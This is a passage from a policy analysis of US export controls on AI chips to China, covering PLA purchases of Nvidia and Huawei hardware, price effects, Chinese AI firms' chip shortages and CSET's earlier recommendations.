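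For a military unit that wants to run a published model, 910Cs are probably good enough. A server with eight of them has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold R1. With 910Bs, which have half the memory, the unit would need two servers. Either setup is less convenient than a newer Nvidia machine, but the PLA can tolerate the inconvenience.

Huawei's chips are less useful for jobs outside AI. Huawei designed its Ascend processors for neural networks, and programs for password guessing or fluid simulation are often written for ordinary GPUs. This may help explain why military buyers kept asking for A100s long after Chinese alternatives appeared. Even for AI, moving a program from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes skilled work that a small laboratory may prefer to avoid.

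Nvidia's advantage remains clearest in training leading models. Developers trained more than 90 percent of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China. The Chinese company Zhipu has since released a model trained on domestic chips. However, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia still led in the largest training jobs. The House Select Committee argues that China cannot yet make chips for this purpose at the scale, yield or sophistication it needs.

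Nvidia is therefore probably right that China makes enough chips to meet the PLA's recorded demand, since the government could give military users priority. But it is wrong that China has "millions to spare". The research firm Trivium China (2026) wrote in April that Chinese AI companies had been warning for months that they lacked the chips to serve their customers.

### What the controls have achieved

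The controls have made military purchases slower and more awkward. Costello said they introduced "a lot of friction" and forced buyers to compromise, although the military eventually found ways around them. The Jamestown study reached a similar conclusion. Cheung writes in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds* that the controls imposed "meaningful constraints until January 2026", when Washington began to license the H200. The constraint lasted longer than that, because Beijing kept almost all the licensed chips out until August.

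Prices have risen too. Northwestern Polytechnical's order works out at about $62,000 per H200, two to three times the $20,000 to $27,000 implied by estimates of Nvidia's licensed sales. Part of the difference may be for installation or other equipment, and Beijing's import restrictions also make the chips scarce. A defence university that wants two chips pays about $70,000 to $84,000 extra, which is unlikely to stop a project it considers important. A company that wants 50,000 would pay at least $1.75 billion extra, and might not find that many.

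Some buyers have settled for older models. Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University bought A100s in 2025 and 2026, years after companies elsewhere had moved to faster chips. The controls are a likely reason, though an A100 is adequate for much university research.

It is harder to show that the controls have made military orders smaller. CSET identified 97 chips, about four per contract, in 24 contracts from 2020, before any of these restrictions existed. The small orders of 2025 and 2026 may simply reflect what laboratories and individual units need.

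The effect on China's civilian AI companies is larger. They have had to ration computing power, and Trivium China says the shortage limits their growth and that their revenue is roughly a hundredth of their US rivals'. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that Beijing eventually agreed to let some of these companies buy a limited number of H200s to relieve a shortage. Yet Trivium China notes that Chinese models have stayed close to the US frontier. If the PLA mostly adopts these models, the controls have so far delayed its access to good AI by much less than the difference in chip supply would suggest.

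American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the controls with those that Western countries coordinated during the Cold War, which delayed their adversaries in getting technology but did not stop them. Bresnick likewise calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the US military time to prepare. Neither estimates how long the delay is.

### Lost sales and Chinese competitors

Huang says the controls have forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. That is less than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. As long as customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell them much of what it might have sold in China. Losing the Chinese market would harm Nvidia more if demand fell, or if Huawei used its Chinese revenue to become a serious competitor abroad.

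Huang also argues that bans backfire by forcing Chinese companies to innovate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. There is good evidence that the bans bring Chinese chip makers new customers. The halt in H20 supplies in April 2025 was one of the two reported reasons for ByteDance's planned Ascend order. Biren, a smaller designer, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, up nearly 2,000 percent from only about $9 million a year earlier.

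Bresnick replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. Its leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so temporarily relaxing the controls would not persuade them to stop subsidising Chinese producers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, takes a similar view in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. It expects H200 sales to help Chinese companies train models in the short term but not to keep them using US chips in the long term.

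Even so, the export controls and Beijing's own blocks on the H20 and H200 have probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips. But Chinese chipmakers cannot quickly increase output to meet the extra demand while advanced manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory are scarce.

### CSET's 2022 warning about an embargo

In its 2022 study of the 2020 contracts, CSET doubted that blacklisting individual buyers would work, but it also warned against an embargo on AI chips for China, which it thought would alienate US partners in the region and threaten the long-term survival of the American chip industry. It recommended controls based on the technical features of high-end chips and said these controls would need allied support. CSET also said there were too many unknowns to say confidently whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access at all.

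BIS adopted much of this approach in October 2022, but applied its performance limits to every buyer in China. This came close to an embargo on the most powerful chips, while weaker ones remained on sale.

The damage CSET feared has not happened so far. Nvidia's revenue rose 65 percent to $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, mostly because of demand outside China. Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers have also complied, although US jurisdiction over their products gave them little choice. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease 2025) calls the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment a political success, but notes that neither country matched all of the US controls.

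In more recent work for CSET, McFaul and Bresnick weigh the risks differently. They accept that tighter restrictions may cost the industry money, but consider inaction far more dangerous. They had evidence that was not available in 2022, above all the PLA's adoption of commercial language models. They also argue for limits on advanced computing, not the complete embargo that CSET rejected. The earlier concern about allies still applies to their proposal. American Action Forum warns that when US rules are stricter than those of Europe and Asia, foreign companies can take the business that American ones give up.
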